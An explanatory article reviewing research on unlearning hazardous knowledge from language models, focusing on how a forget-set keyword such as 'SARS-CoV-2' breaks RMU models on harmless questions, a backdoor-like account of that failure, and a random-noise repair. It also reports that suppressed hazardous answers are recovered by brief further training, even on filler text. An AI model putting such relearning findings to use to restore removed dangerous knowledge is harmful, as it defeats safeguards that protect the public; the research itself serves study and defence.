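# How keywords from an unlearned subject break RMU models on harmless questions

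## How RMU works and how a stray keyword breaks it

Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished language model while keeping the rest. It was first developed for privacy, where a person may demand that a company delete their data, and safety researchers later applied it to dangerous knowledge. A model trained on much of the public web learns some virology and some hacking, and a developer may want to remove that knowledge before releasing the model. The clean way to do so is to train a new model from scratch on the same text without the documents that contain it. In *Position*, a paper on how researchers measure unlearning, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) treat such a retrained model as the ideal comparison. They explain that almost nobody has one because the training data are often unavailable and the computing would cost too much.

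Current unlearning methods are approximations. The developer collects two sets of text: a forget set, which contains the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, on which the model's behavior should stay the same. The developer trains the model a little further on both, then tests it with exam questions.

For hazardous knowledge, the test questions and forget sets usually come from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Nathaniel Li and colleagues published in 2024. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry serve as a proxy for dangerous expertise without revealing it. Its forget set for biology consists of scientific papers. Models are also tested on MMLU, an older general-knowledge test with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from law to anatomy. Questions on both tests have four options, so random guessing scores 25%. A perfect unlearning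 method would lower a model's WMDP score to about 25% without changing its MMLU score.

Li and colleagues released Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) along with the WMDP benchmark. On Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, RMU came fairly close to that ideal. In the figures that Thaker and colleagues reprint from the original paper, the model's score on WMDP's biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2% and its cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Its score on MT-Bench, which grades conversation out of ten, fell from 7.33 to 7.10. A reader would conclude from these results that the hazardous knowledge was gone, or at least out of reach, and that ordinary users would hardly notice the change.

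### The two halves of the loss

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each of its layers it computes a vector of numbers for every token, the hidden representation, and the layers above work from those vectors. RMU picks one layer and trains the model to lower this quantity, the loss:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\,\lVert h(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\,\lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

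Here $x_f$ is text from the forget set and $x_r$ is text from the retain set. The model being trained has hidden representation $h$, and a frozen copy of the original model has hidden representation $h_0$ for the same text. The developer draws the random unit vector $u$ once, before training, and keeps it fixed. The coefficient $c$ sets the length of the target vector, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second half of the loss relative to the first.

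The first half of the loss pulls the representation of every forget-set token towards the same point, $c\,u$, whether the token came from a sentence about viral replication or one about protein folding. Since $u$ is random, that point is unrelated to the text's subject, and the upper layers can no longer produce an answer from the vector they receive. The second half increases when the representation of retain-set text drifts from the original model's.

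The loss has no term for a harmless question that contains a virology word. Each training text counts towards only one half of the loss. A passage from a virology paper counts towards the first half, and a passage from an encyclopedia counts towards the second.

A model could achieve a low loss here in two ways. It could scramble its representations when a passage as a whole is about virology, or it could scramble them at any virology word, whatever the context. Both produce nearly the same representations on the training texts, and therefore nearly the same loss, so training does little to favour the first over the second. The second looks easier to learn, because a distinctive word shows up in a token or two, while the subject of a passage has to be inferred from many.

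The retain set cannot contain the term "SARS-CoV-2", because Li and colleagues used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles from 2016, and the virus was named in 2020. The model is therefore never trained to keep its representations unchanged on text that includes the term.

### Swapping one wrong answer

Thaker and colleagues tested for this gap by replacing a randomly chosen wrong option in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the forget set. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Huu-Tien, Thanh-Tung and colleagues (2026) later ran a version of this test on more models and proposed an explanation and a repair that uses random noise. The first version of their paper, released in January 2025 as *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025), covered only representation misdirection,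 the family made up of RMU and its variants. In May 2025 they retitled the paper and widened its claims to unlearning methods in general, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2026.

The example in the paper is a multiple-choice question about the facial nerve, which moves the muscles of the face. It has four options, and the name of a coronavirus replaces one of the three wrong ones. Everything else stays the same, so anyone who knew the answer still knows it. Guessing becomes slightly easier, because a virus is plainly not the answer to a question about a nerve, which leaves three candidates instead of four.

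An RMU model processes the prompt's tokens from left to right, and the representation of each token can draw on everything before it. Up to the swapped option, the prompt looks like ordinary text, on which the second half of the loss has kept the model's behaviour close to the original. On the keyword's tokens, the first half of the loss has trained the model to produce something near $c\,u$. Every later token can draw on that output, including the last one, where the model picks its letter. It doesn't matter much which option contains the keyword, because the model chooses a letter after reading all four. This is probably how the keyword affects the answer, but the accuracy scores alone show only the damage and cannot confirm how it happens.

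(A small oddity: the main text of Huu-Tien and colleagues names the keyword as "SARS-CoV-2", but their sample prompt prints "SARS-CoV-19", which is not the name of any virus and looks like a blend of SARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19. It is unclear which string the reported scores belong to.)

For the swap, Thaker and colleagues deliberately assumed the weakest opponent they could justify, a well-meaning user who asks coherent questions in plain English. They ruled out optimised attack strings and misspellings. They also removed 265 questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", where an absurd option might be correct. Of these, 21 were in college biology and none were in virology.

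### How much accuracy the swap costs

Thaker and colleagues found that the original Zephyr-7B generally did a little better after the swap, as expected. The RMU model lost 28% across MMLU and nearly 30% on college biology, which they describe as a fall to near-random performance. They presumably mean percentage points, because taking 28 points off the 57.1% that Li and colleagues reported leaves about 29%, close to guessing, whereas a 28% relative drop would leave about 41%. College chemistry and virology fell less, and the virology score was already low before the swap.

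They also tested a version of RMU hardened with targeted latent adversarial training, in which an adversary disturbs the model's internal representations during training so that the model learns to keep its behaviour under such disturbances. This version did worse than random in every category. If the keyword merely removed the information the model needs, the model should score near 25%. A score clearly below that means something is steering the model away from the right answer. The model may be choosing the option that contains the keyword, and counting which wrong letters it chose would show whether it is.

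Huu-Tien and colleagues call their version of the test perturbed MMLU. Their scores for the models without the noise repair are as follows.

| Model | MMLU | Perturbed MMLU | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 58.4% | 59.8% | +1.4 |
| Zephyr-7B after RMU | 56.8% | 47.3% | −9.5 |
| Llama-3-8B after RMU | 60.3% | 34.4% | −25.9 |
| Mistral-7B after RMU | 58.2% | 27.2% | −31.0 |

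The argument depends heavily on the first row, which is the control. If the swap made the questions harder, every model would lose points, and the losses couldn't be attributed to unlearning. The original Zephyr instead gains, from 58.4% to 59.8%. A model that knew some answers for certain and guessed blindly at the rest would gain more. A score of 58.4% on four options would mean it knew about 45% of the answers, and ruling out one option would raise its score to about 63%. Real models don't divide questions so neatly, but the smaller gain leaves some room for the odd option to be a mild distraction even to a model that has unlearned nothing.

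The effect after RMU is much larger than that mild distraction. The RMU version of Zephyr trails the original by 1.6 points on plain MMLU, a gap a developer would see and accept, but by 12.5 points on perturbed MMLU. The test has about 14,000 questions, so chance accounts for well under a point of either score.

The 9.5-point loss is about a third of the 28 points that Thaker and colleagues measured for RMU on the same base model. Different training settings could explain the difference. The keyword could too, because if the group that measured 9.5 points really used "SARS-CoV-19", it tested a string that the forget set would contain rarely or never. Neither explanation has been tested. Until somebody runs both versions side by side, it would be unwise to quote either figure as the loss a keyword causes on Zephyr.

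The losses in the other two models are back at the earlier level. After RMU, Mistral-7B scores 27.2% on perturbed MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and 58.2% on the same questions with the original wrong option in place. Llama-3-8B's margin above guessing falls from 35 points to about nine. Huu-Tien and colleagues give no scores for the untreated versions of these two models, so the control exists only for Zephyr. It seems unlikely that an untreated Mistral would lose 31 points because one of the options named a virus, but the comparison would have been easy to run.

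The contrast between Mistral and Zephyr is also odd because Zephyr is Mistral-7B with additional training to make it a chat assistant. The two models went through the same unlearning method but lost 31 and 9.5 points, so the base model's architecture can't fully explain the size of the failure.

### Low scores with no keyword added

Huu-Tien and colleagues report that the RMU versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B also score low on unaltered questions from two MMLU subjects, College Biology and Computer Security. Stray keywords may not explain these scores, even though the questions are harmless and some of them must contain words from the forget sets.

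But a simpler explanation is that the training removed more than it should have. College biology is closely related to the biology that RMU is supposed to remove, and computer security is closely related to hacking. The model would then fail because it can no longer get at the answer, whatever words are in the prompt. Low scores on these subjects fit over-broad forgetting and a keyword effect equally well, and without the original models' scores we can't tell how far the two models fell.

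Zephyr allows a better comparison, because the figures from Li and colleagues that Thaker and colleagues reprint include the scores before and after:

- On virology the model drops from 52.4% to 25.9%. That is no better than guessing, on unaltered questions.
- On computer security it drops from 65% to 45%.
- On college biology it drops only from 68.1% to 63.2%, or seven questions out of 144.

The virology result looks like over-broad forgetting, or at least a keyword test can't show otherwise, because nearly every question in the subject is full of virology words. The college biology result is more informative because the RMU model could still answer most of those questions. When Thaker and colleagues changed one wrong option in each, its score fell by nearly 30 points. The model needed the knowledge to get the unaltered questions right, so the keyword caused the drop. The swap test is therefore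 better evidence than a low score on a neighbouring subject, because it changes the word and holds the knowledge fixed.

### What makes the failure worse

Huu-Tien and colleagues studied two factors that affect how much accuracy the RMU model loses on perturbed MMLU. One is the coefficient $c$, the length of the target vector. The model loses more accuracy as $c$ increases.

Some arithmetic makes this unsurprising. Write $h_0$ for the place where the original model would put the keyword's representation. If training moves it all the way to the target, the squared distance it travels is

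$$\lVert c\,u - h_0 \rVert^2 = c^2 - 2c\,(u \cdot h_0) + \lVert h_0 \rVert^2$$

In a space of several thousand dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given vector, so the middle term is small and the distance grows with $c$. A larger $c$ therefore moves the keyword's representation further from anything the upper layers received in their original training and causes a larger disturbance in the tokens that draw on it. If $c$ differed between the groups or the models, that alone could explain much of the spread between 9.5 and 31 points. Lowering $c$ would presumably reduce the side effect, but it would also weaken RMU's effect on the text it is meant to scramble.

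Forget-set words also do more damage when they are closer in meaning to the documents they come from. The failure therefore comes in degrees, and a score from one keyword is a poor guide to the next. This affects ordinary users because the words closest in meaning to a virology paper are the ones that a student, a nurse or a journalist would naturally use in a harmless question that touches on the subject.

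## Whether the failure belongs to RMU or to unlearning in general

The explanation so far depends on RMU's loss, which uses a fixed random vector as its target. Most unlearning methods have no such vector, but Huu-Tien and colleagues argue that unlearning creates something like a backdoor whenever it trains a model to behave abnormally on a forget set and normally on a retain set. They argue that a stray keyword then triggers this backdoor.

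### Forgetting as a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker trains into a model by tampering with its training data. Suppose the model sorts photographs of road signs. The attacker puts a yellow sticker on a few hundred stop signs and labels them as speed limits. The trained model does well on ordinary photographs, so its owner notices nothing, but it classifies any stop sign with the yellow sticker as a speed limit. The sticker is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target label.

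RMU training has the same parts. The forget set corresponds to the doctored photographs, the retain set to the untouched ones, and the fixed vector $c\,u$ to the target label. The keyword is the trigger, since a word found only in the forget set predicts very well which texts' activations should be moved to $c\,u$. The developer checks the model on plain MMLU, where such words are rare, and sees a normal score. When a harmless question contains the word, the model processes the question partly as if it came from a virology paper.

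Huu-Tien and colleagues qualify the comparison by noting that the model learns no new malicious ability. Nobody chose the trigger, and setting it off only makes the model perform worse.

The account is appealing because it explains how a model can pass the usual tests and still break on a single word, as a successfully backdoored model normally does. It also doesn't depend on the random vector. Gradient ascent, the oldest of these methods, trains the model to make forget-set text less likely. It also uses two separate sets of text, so a rule about single words could be the easiest way to tell them apart, as with RMU. If so, every method that uses two such sets should be at risk.

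The backdoor analogy is looser here because unlearning gives the model more clues to use. A doctored stop sign differs from a clean one only by its sticker, so the model has to use the sticker. Keywords are just one of many clues that separate a virology paper from a Wikipedia article, which also differ in general vocabulary, style and structure. The backdoor account therefore makes a keyword failure likely but not inevitable, and different unlearning methods could come to rely on different clues.

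### Theorem 1 and its assumption

Huu-Tien and colleagues also prove a theorem about how the disturbance reaches the output. Let $h$ be the hidden representation for a harmless question, and let $g$ stand for the layers above, which turn $h$ into the output. They assume that a keyword adds a small amount of Gaussian noise to the representation:

$$h_{\text{key}} = h + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \eta I)$$

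The noise has average zero, the same variance $\eta$ in every coordinate and no preferred direction. Theorem 1 gives the resulting shift in the output:

$$\Delta = g(h+\varepsilon) - g(h) \approx J^{\top}\varepsilon, \qquad \Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; \eta\, J^{\top}J)$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that gives the change in each output per unit change in each number of $h$, with one column per output. The proof is that the upper layers are nearly linear for a small enough disturbance, and a linear function of Gaussian noise is also Gaussian. The variance of a single output is $\eta$ times the squared length of its column in $J$. A keyword therefore does more damage if it moves the representation further or if the upper layers are more sensitive to movement.

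This is correct, but it would also hold for any smooth network and any small random disturbance, including an untreated Zephyr model given an unexpected word. Unlearning enters the theorem only through $\eta$. (Training may change $J$ as well, but the theorem gives no reason why it should grow.) The theorem assumes that unlearning makes $\eta$ large for forget keywords and leaves it small for other words, and this is the claim that needs support.

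The assumption also sits uneasily with the backdoor account it is meant to support. A trigger pulls towards one fixed vector, whereas noise with average zero pulls nowhere in particular. If the keyword adds a steady displacement $m$ on top of the noise, the output shift becomes

$$\Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(J^{\top}m,\; \eta\, J^{\top}J)$$

The difference should be visible in the answers. Pure noise can lower accuracy only to about 25%, while a steady displacement can lower it further, as happened with the hardened version of RMU that Thaker and colleagues tested. Calling the change "small" is also a problem, because RMU's target can lie far from ordinary representations. The linear approximation is least reliable for large displacements, which probably cause the worst failures.

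A possible defence of the Gaussian assumption is that the pull towards $c\,u$ acts on the keyword's own tokens, and the displacement might look like noise by the last token, where the model picks its letter. Huu-Tien and colleagues support the assumption with a plot of the shifts they measured. But individual numbers can have a bell-shaped spread even if the shifts share a direction, because the coordinates of one fixed vector can have that spread too. Averaging the whole shift vectors over thousands of questions would be a better check. Independent noise would cancel to almost nothing, while a pull towards $c\,u$ would remain.

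### Preference-based methods on the keyword test

Since the theorem applies to every network, it can't tell us which unlearning methods fail. That takes test scores, and Huu-Tien and colleagues have some for preference-based unlearning, which works on what the model is likely to write and sets no target for its hidden representations. The best-known such method is Negative Preference Optimization (NPO). *MUSE* (2024), an unlearning benchmark by Weijia Shi and colleagues, gives its loss as

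$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{p(x_f)}{p_0(x_f)}\right)\right]$$

where $p(x_f)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to a forget-set text, $p_0(x_f)$ is the original model's probability for it, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Write $r$ for the ratio $p/p_0$. Differentiating shows that NPO pushes the text's log-probability down with a force of $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. The force is 1 at the start and fades as the text becomes less likely. Under gradient ascent it stays at 1 for ever, which is why that method so easily wrecks a model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) adds a replacement answer for the model to prefer, typically "I don't know".

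Developers combine these losses with a term for the retain set. In a method's name, "KL" means this term keeps the model's output probabilities close to the original's, and "MSE" means it penalises squared distance from the original model.

On Zephyr-7B, RMU's perturbed MMLU score was 47.3%. Huu-Tien and colleagues report 29.4% for NPO+KL and 24.9% for DPO+MSE, the latter no better than random guessing. If the NPO+KL model's unperturbed score was close to the original Zephyr's 58.4%, the keyword lowered it by almost 30 points, about three times the drop for RMU. On these numbers, RMU is one of the milder cases, and its random vector can't be the underlying cause of the failure.

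### BLUR finds the opposite

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) ran much the same test and got a very different result. Their benchmark, BLUR, comes from the Carnegie Mellon group that first reported the keyword failure. Instead of a single keyword, they used a list of terms, which they extracted automatically from every article in the WMDP forget set. For each MMLU question, they replaced one random wrong option with a random term from the list. In their example, an abstract algebra question gets the option "Mpro", an enzyme of the SARS-CoV-2 virus.

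Several methods were used to unlearn the biology and cybersecurity sets from Zephyr-7B. One of these, SCRUB, trains the model so that its outputs differ from those of a frozen copy of itself on the forget set and match them on the retain set.

| Method on Zephyr-7B | MMLU | With a keyword from BLUR's list | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 61.01% | 49.67% | −11.34 |
| Gradient ascent | 57.82% | 58.45% | +0.63 |
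| NPO | 57.45% | 56.81% | −0.64 |
| NPO+KL | 57.61% | 59.46% | +1.85 |
| SCRUB | 59.61% | 60.23% | +0.62 |

Only the RMU model's score drops much when questions contain keywords from the unlearned subject. Hu and colleagues give no score for Zephyr before unlearning, but the other four models are a decent substitute because they have the same base model as RMU, were tested on the same questions, and lost almost nothing.

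Hu and colleagues repeated the swap without RMU on three other unlearning tasks: the Harry Potter books, a set of 200 famous people (RWKU) and a set of invented authors (TOFU). Across 15 comparisons, the largest loss is about 0.6 points, and on TOFU every method gains between 3.7 and 5.3 points. The Harry Potter results deserve little weight because four of those five models score between 26% and 28% on plain MMLU. Guessing would score 25%, so the swap could hardly lower their scores.

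Their explanation is that gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB lowered the probability of writing the forget-set terms, so an option containing one looks even less likely to be right. That may be part of the reason. But the model answers with a letter, so a lower probability of writing "Mpro" would also have to lower the probability of writing "C". Even the untreated Zephyr gained 1.4 points from such a swap, so gains of one or two points need no further explanation. RMU's different result does need explaining, and the most likely reason is that RMU directly changes what the model computes when it reads a word, while the other methods train it on what to write.

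The two studies contradict each other most on NPO+KL. Both groups used it to remove WMDP knowledge from Zephyr-7B and then put a forget keyword into MMLU, but one model scored 59.5% and the other 29.4%.

### When a whole hazardous question comes along

The methods that pass BLUR's keyword test do much worse on its open-ended test. Hu and colleagues rewrote WMDP's biology and chemistry questions to require written answers, and joined each to a question from a college subject such as astronomy or sociology. One prompt combines a puzzle about norovirus DNA with a request to explain Euler's theorem in number theory. Before unlearning, Zephyr answers both halves. After gradient ascent with the KL term, it can still give a recognisable version of Euler's theorem, scattered with junk tokens, when that question comes alone, but its answer to the joined prompt contains nothing about Euler.

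Hu and colleagues scored this by measuring how much of the wording of the original model's answer to the harmless question alone reappeared, in the same order, in the unlearned model's answer. On WMDP, adding the hazardous question reduced the overlap from 0.234 to 0.056 for gradient ascent, from 0.196 to 0.032 for NPO+KL, and from 0.334 to 0.104 for SCRUB. Across all five methods, the overlap fell by 69% to 84%. On the Harry Potter and famous-people tasks, it fell by about half to nearly three quarters.

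BLUR doesn't show how much of this would happen to a model that had unlearned nothing, because Hu and colleagues did not report the untreated model's overlap on joined questions. An untreated model also has to divide its answer between two subjects, and would be unlikely to repeat its earlier wording exactly. BLUR does report perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. The perplexity of the untreated Zephyr's own answers rose from 1.38 on harmless WMDP questions to 2.12 on joined ones, so joining questions has some effect even without unlearning.

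Huu-Tien and colleagues did measure an untreated model in a related test, on the part of *MUSE* that uses BBC news articles. Its score on retain questions fell from 64.2 to 51.8 when forget-set material was present, a loss of 12 points without any unlearning. The 64.2 looks doubtful because Shi and colleagues give their untreated news model 55.2 on retain questions and 63.9 on forget questions. It may be a forget score listed as a retain score, in which case the true loss is nearer three points. A control matters in either case, but the size of the untreated model's loss is uncertain by a factor of about four.

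Jeung, Yoon and No (2025) used a better comparison in *SEPS*, pairing a retain question with either a forget question or a second retain question. Both prompts contain two questions, so a difference in score suggests that the forget question is responsible. They worked with TOFU, a dataset with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors, and a version of Llama-2 that had learned the answers.

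For gradient ascent and NPO, the comparison confirms BLUR's result. When the prompt includes a forget question, the score on the retain question drops to roughly what the model gets on forget questions alone, even if the retain question comes first. In that case, a model that answers in order finishes the retain answer before writing anything about the forgotten author, so its own garbled output can't explain the drop. Reading the forget question must cause some of it, which is evidence against the idea that RMU impairs reading while the other methods impair only writing.

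Models trained with DPO or plain refusal training have a different fault. They often fail the second question even in the control, where both are retain questions and the prompt contains no forget material. Each of their training examples held one question and one answer, and Jeung and colleagues conclude that the models overfitted to that format. Some failures that look like contamination by hazardous content therefore occur because the models can't handle two questions.

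Jeung and colleagues then trained models on prompts that mix forget and retain questions, which made the models much better at distinguishing the two, even with eight questions in one prompt. This is the best evidence for a general cause of the kind Huu-Tien and colleagues propose, because ordinary unlearning methods never train on mixed text, and adding some reduces the problem. The result doesn't show that a single word is enough to trigger the failure, since a full question about a forgotten author contains far more forget-set material than one out-of-place answer option in a test.

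Hu and colleagues also tried 50 questions that can't be split into halves, such as how the One Ring and the Elder Wand reflect the corrupting influence of power. After the models had unlearned Harry Potter, an AI judge scored their grasp of *The Lord of the Rings* below 3 out of 5 in more than 80% of cases. But Llama-2 also made a basic error before unlearning, claiming in its sample answer that the One Ring is not a physical object. It's also unclear how a model that should know only half of the comparison ought to answer.

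The keyword failure is well documented for RMU, but whether it affects preference-based methods is disputed. The joined-question failure is well documented for preference-based methods, but RMU was not tested on BLUR's joined questions or included in the ten methods that Jeung and colleagues compared on TOFU. It is fair to attribute the broad problem, that models handle mixed prompts badly, to unlearning in general. It is still a conjecture that the keyword failure is equally general.

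### Why the two keyword studies might disagree

The choice of keywords probably doesn't explain the conflict. Huu-Tien and colleagues used one prominent virus name, while BLUR draws at random from a long list that must include many obscure terms. But BLUR's keywords lowered RMU's score by 11.3 points, slightly more than the 9.5 that Huu-Tien and colleagues measured on the same base model, so they aren't too weak to have an effect. For the keywords to explain the conflict, NPO would have to be sensitive to the virus name but not to the list, even though RMU is about equally sensitive to both, which would be a strange coincidence.

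Training strength seems a more promising explanation. An NPO run can stop early or late, and heavier training should do more collateral damage. The BLUR paper gives neither its training settings nor its models' accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions after unlearning, so it's unclear whether its NPO models had forgotten as much as its RMU model. If they could still answer most of those questions correctly, there would be little reason to expect a virology word to disrupt their answers.

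However, one can't simply call those models lightly trained. The NPO+KL model's answers to harmless questions had a perplexity of 447 under the untreated Zephyr, compared with 1.38 for Zephyr's own answers. The NPO+KL model would be useless as a chatbot, yet it scores 57.6% on MMLU, so a model can evidently lose most of its ability to write and still answer multiple-choice questions.

BLUR's relearning experiment suggests that the suppressed answers were also easy to recover. Hu and colleagues trained the NPO model further on text that was related to the forget set but did not contain the answers. The overlap between its answers to hazardous questions and the untreated model's rose from 0.08 to 0.26. Even training on Lorem Ipsum, a dummy Latin filler text, raised it to 0.15. For the gradient ascent model, the overlap rose from 0.12 to 0.31 with related text and to 0.15 with Lorem Ipsum. These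 results are consistent with unlearning that mostly changed what the models would write, though they are indirect evidence about how the models process a keyword.

The checkpoints and prompts probably differ as well. BLUR's RMU model scores 61.0% on plain MMLU, above the 58.4% that Huu-Tien and colleagues found for Zephyr before any unlearning. RMU is unlikely to have improved the model. More likely the two groups prompted it differently, for instance with a different number of worked examples, and that alone could change how much one odd option matters. It is safer to compare differences within each study than scores across them.

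A shared test could settle most of this. As a first step, which needs no training, the two groups could exchange their NPO+KL models and run both sets of keywords on both models with one prompt format. If the model that scored 29.4% also collapses on BLUR's list, and the one that scored 59.5% is unaffected by "SARS-CoV-2", the difference comes from the training. If both models collapse on "SARS-CoV-2" and neither does on BLUR's list, the difference comes from the choice of keyword.

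The fuller version would train models with RMU, NPO, DPO and gradient ascent until each reached the same multiple-choice score on WMDP, then compare how much accuracy each lost from plain to perturbed MMLU. It should include the untreated Zephyr and a control word that is equally out of place but absent from the forget set, such as the name of a medieval coin. If the control word also lowers a model's accuracy, the model has become fragile in general, and a drop caused by virology words would not be evidence of a backdoor.

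## Whether random noise during training repairs the failure

Huu-Tien and colleagues treat the retain half of an unlearning loss as a defence against the backdoor that the forget half creates. Their repair, Random Noise Augmentation (RNA), changes only the retain half. It adds almost no computation, and a developer can add it to any method that compares the model being trained with a frozen copy of the original.

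### Noise in the training target

Each training step with RNA goes as follows:

1. The frozen original model reads a passage from the retain set.
2. At one chosen layer, the training code draws a fresh random vector $\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \nu I)$ and adds it to the hidden representation.
3. The layers above process the disturbed representation as usual.
4. The result becomes the target that the model in training has to match on the same passage.

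In the RMU experiments, the noise enters at layer 7, the same layer where RMU compares representations, so the target is $h_0 + \delta$. Preference-based methods compare output probabilities, so the noise passes through all the later layers before it reaches the target.

Noise is an old way to make networks less sensitive, but it usually goes into the input. The model sees a disturbed input and has to produce the clean answer $y$. If the layers $g$ are nearly linear, the average squared error is then

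$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\,\lVert g(h+\delta) - y \rVert^2 \approx \lVert g(h) - y \rVert^2 + \nu\,\lVert J \rVert^2$$

and training shrinks the Jacobian $J$, which makes the output less sensitive to disturbances. RNA does the reverse. The model in training reads clean text and has to match a disturbed answer, so nothing in the loss rewards it for ignoring a disturbance. The noise also never shows the model a forget keyword in a harmless setting.

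For RMU, averaging over the noise gives an even starker result. Write $d$ for the number of coordinates in the representation. The retain half of the loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\,\lVert h - h_0 - \delta \rVert^2 = \lVert h - h_0 \rVert^2 - 2\,(h-h_0)\cdot\mathbb{E}[\delta] + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2 = \lVert h - h_0 \rVert^2 + \nu d$$

The middle term vanishes because the noise averages zero, and the last term is a constant that training can't change. The average loss therefore has the same gradient and minima as it does without noise. RNA can affect an RMU model only because training takes a limited number of steps, and each step follows a gradient with a random part added.

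That random part is large. Huu-Tien and colleagues got their best RMU result with $\nu = 0.03$. Zephyr's representations have 4,096 coordinates, so a typical $\delta$ has length $\sqrt{0.03 \times 4096}$, or about 11. The vector $c\,u$ that scrambles the hazardous text has length 6.5 in the same experiments. (This takes $\nu$ as a variance, which is how the paper defines it.)

Huu-Tien and colleagues explain the benefit differently. They argue that RNA smooths the loss surface around the retain-set representations and pushes the model towards flat minima, where a small shift in the representation barely raises the loss. This can't be literally true for RMU, because the noise doesn't change the shape of its average loss surface. A weaker version might be true, since noisy steps tend to move a model out of narrow valleys and leave it in wide ones. But those valleys are wide with respect to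 the model's weights, and a keyword shifts its representations. Testing the weaker version would require measuring whether the upper layers react less to such shifts after RNA.

The argument is stronger for preference-based methods. The upper layers are not linear, so the average of the noisy outputs differs slightly from the original output. The model then learns to match that average instead of the original, which does change the loss.

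### What Theorem 2 guarantees

Huu-Tien and colleagues describe RNA as having theoretical guarantees, and Theorem 2 is the main one. Let $\Delta_u$ be the change in loss that a keyword causes in the plain unlearned model, and $\Delta_{\text{RNA}}$ the change it causes in the model trained with noise. They count the keyword's effect as rejected when the ratio of the two is zero or negative, and they give the probability as

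$$P\left[\frac{\Delta_{\text{RNA}}}{\Delta_u} \le 0\right] \approx \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left[\frac{\sqrt{\eta/\nu}}{1+r}\right]$$

Here $\eta$ is the variance of the disturbance from the keyword, as in Theorem 1, and $\nu$ is the variance of RNA's noise. $r$ is the ratio of the loss gradient's length with the keyword to its length without it.

If the two variances are equal and the keyword doesn't change the length of the gradient, then $r = 1$ and the formula gives $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(0.5)$, or about 0.35.

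Even that is slightly too high, because the proof contains a small error. It divides one Gaussian variable by another. The numerator has variance $\nu(\lVert g_{\text{key}}\rVert^2 + \lVert g\rVert^2)$, where $g_{\text{key}}$ and $g$ are the gradients with and without the keyword, and the denominator has variance $\eta\lVert g\rVert^2$. The ratio of their standard deviations is $\sqrt{\nu/\eta}\,\sqrt{1+r^2}$, but the proof uses $\sqrt{\nu/\eta}\,(1+r)$. With the correct term, the example gives about 0.30.

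Either way, the probability stays below one half, however much noise the developer adds. This guarantee is weak, and it is weaker still because the noise makes the keyword's effect larger in half of all cases. This follows from the proof, where the ratio of the two changes equals 1 plus a random variable that is symmetric around zero. In the worked example, the noise reverses the effect about 30% of the time, shrinks it about 20% of the time and enlarges it the other 50%.

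The theorem also assumes that the finished model's representations are noisy at inference. But RNA adds noise only during training, and only to the targets, so a finished RNA model always produces the same representation for the same prompt.

The assumption makes more sense in an earlier setting. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, proved a very similar theorem about image classifiers that add noise to their hidden features each time they run. Their opponent changes an image a little, asks the classifier for its scores, and keeps the change if it brings the image closer to being misclassified. If the noise turns that feedback into a coin flip, the attacker wanders about and gets nowhere, so a probability near one half is a good result for the defender. Somebody asking a harmless question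 about the facial nerve gets no benefit from a coin flip. (The formula of Nguyen and colleagues has a factor of $2\nu$ where the gradients are equal, which agrees with $\sqrt{1+r^2}$ and not with $1+r$.)

### Accuracy with the repair

RNA works on the main test, even though the theory gives little reason to expect it to. Huu-Tien and colleagues compared it on Zephyr-7B with weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to prevent overfitting. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step, and dropout sets a random tenth of the values at layer 7 to zero during training.

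The comparison includes two variants of RMU. Adaptive RMU scales the target vector's length to that of the original representation, and RSV (Random Steering Vector) adds a random vector to the original representation instead of replacing it. SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't use a frozen copy of the original model in the forget half of its loss. The table gives accuracy on perturbed MMLU, where the untreated Zephyr scores 59.8%.

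| Method | No repair | Weight decay | Dropout | RNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 47.3% | 49.7% | 49.4% | 52.3% |
| Adaptive RMU | 43.3% | 39.2% | 40.4% | 56.6% |
| RSV | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.9% | 56.4% |
| NPO+KL | 29.4% | 24.8% | 30.5% | 48.0% |
| NPO+MSE | 43.2% | 38.7% | 58.7% | 46.3% |
| DPO+KL | 40.8% | 36.1% | 27.9% | 47.1% |
| DPO+MSE | 24.9% | 30.1% | 27.8% | 56.0% |
| SimNPO+KL | 33.3% | 45.4% | 34.7% | 41.9% |
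| SimNPO+MSE | 31.2% | 48.5% | 37.5% | 52.5% |

RNA improves all nine methods, some by a very large amount. It changes plain MMLU accuracy by less than a point. WMDP accuracy, which should stay low, rises by 1.2 to 1.6 points for RMU and its two variants and by as much as 3.3 points for DPO+MSE. Weight decay, an ordinary training setting, beats RNA on SimNPO+KL and comes within four points of it on SimNPO+MSE, so SimNPO can get much of the improvement without RNA.

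RNA also improves other models' accuracy on harmless questions that contain the keyword. The RMU version of Llama-3-8B gains 12.9 points, reaching 47.3%, and that of Mistral-7B gains 15.0 points, reaching 42.2%. Each recovers about half of the accuracy it lost to the keyword. With NPO+KL, the gains are 21 and 22 points, but WMDP accuracy also rises by about five points on each model.

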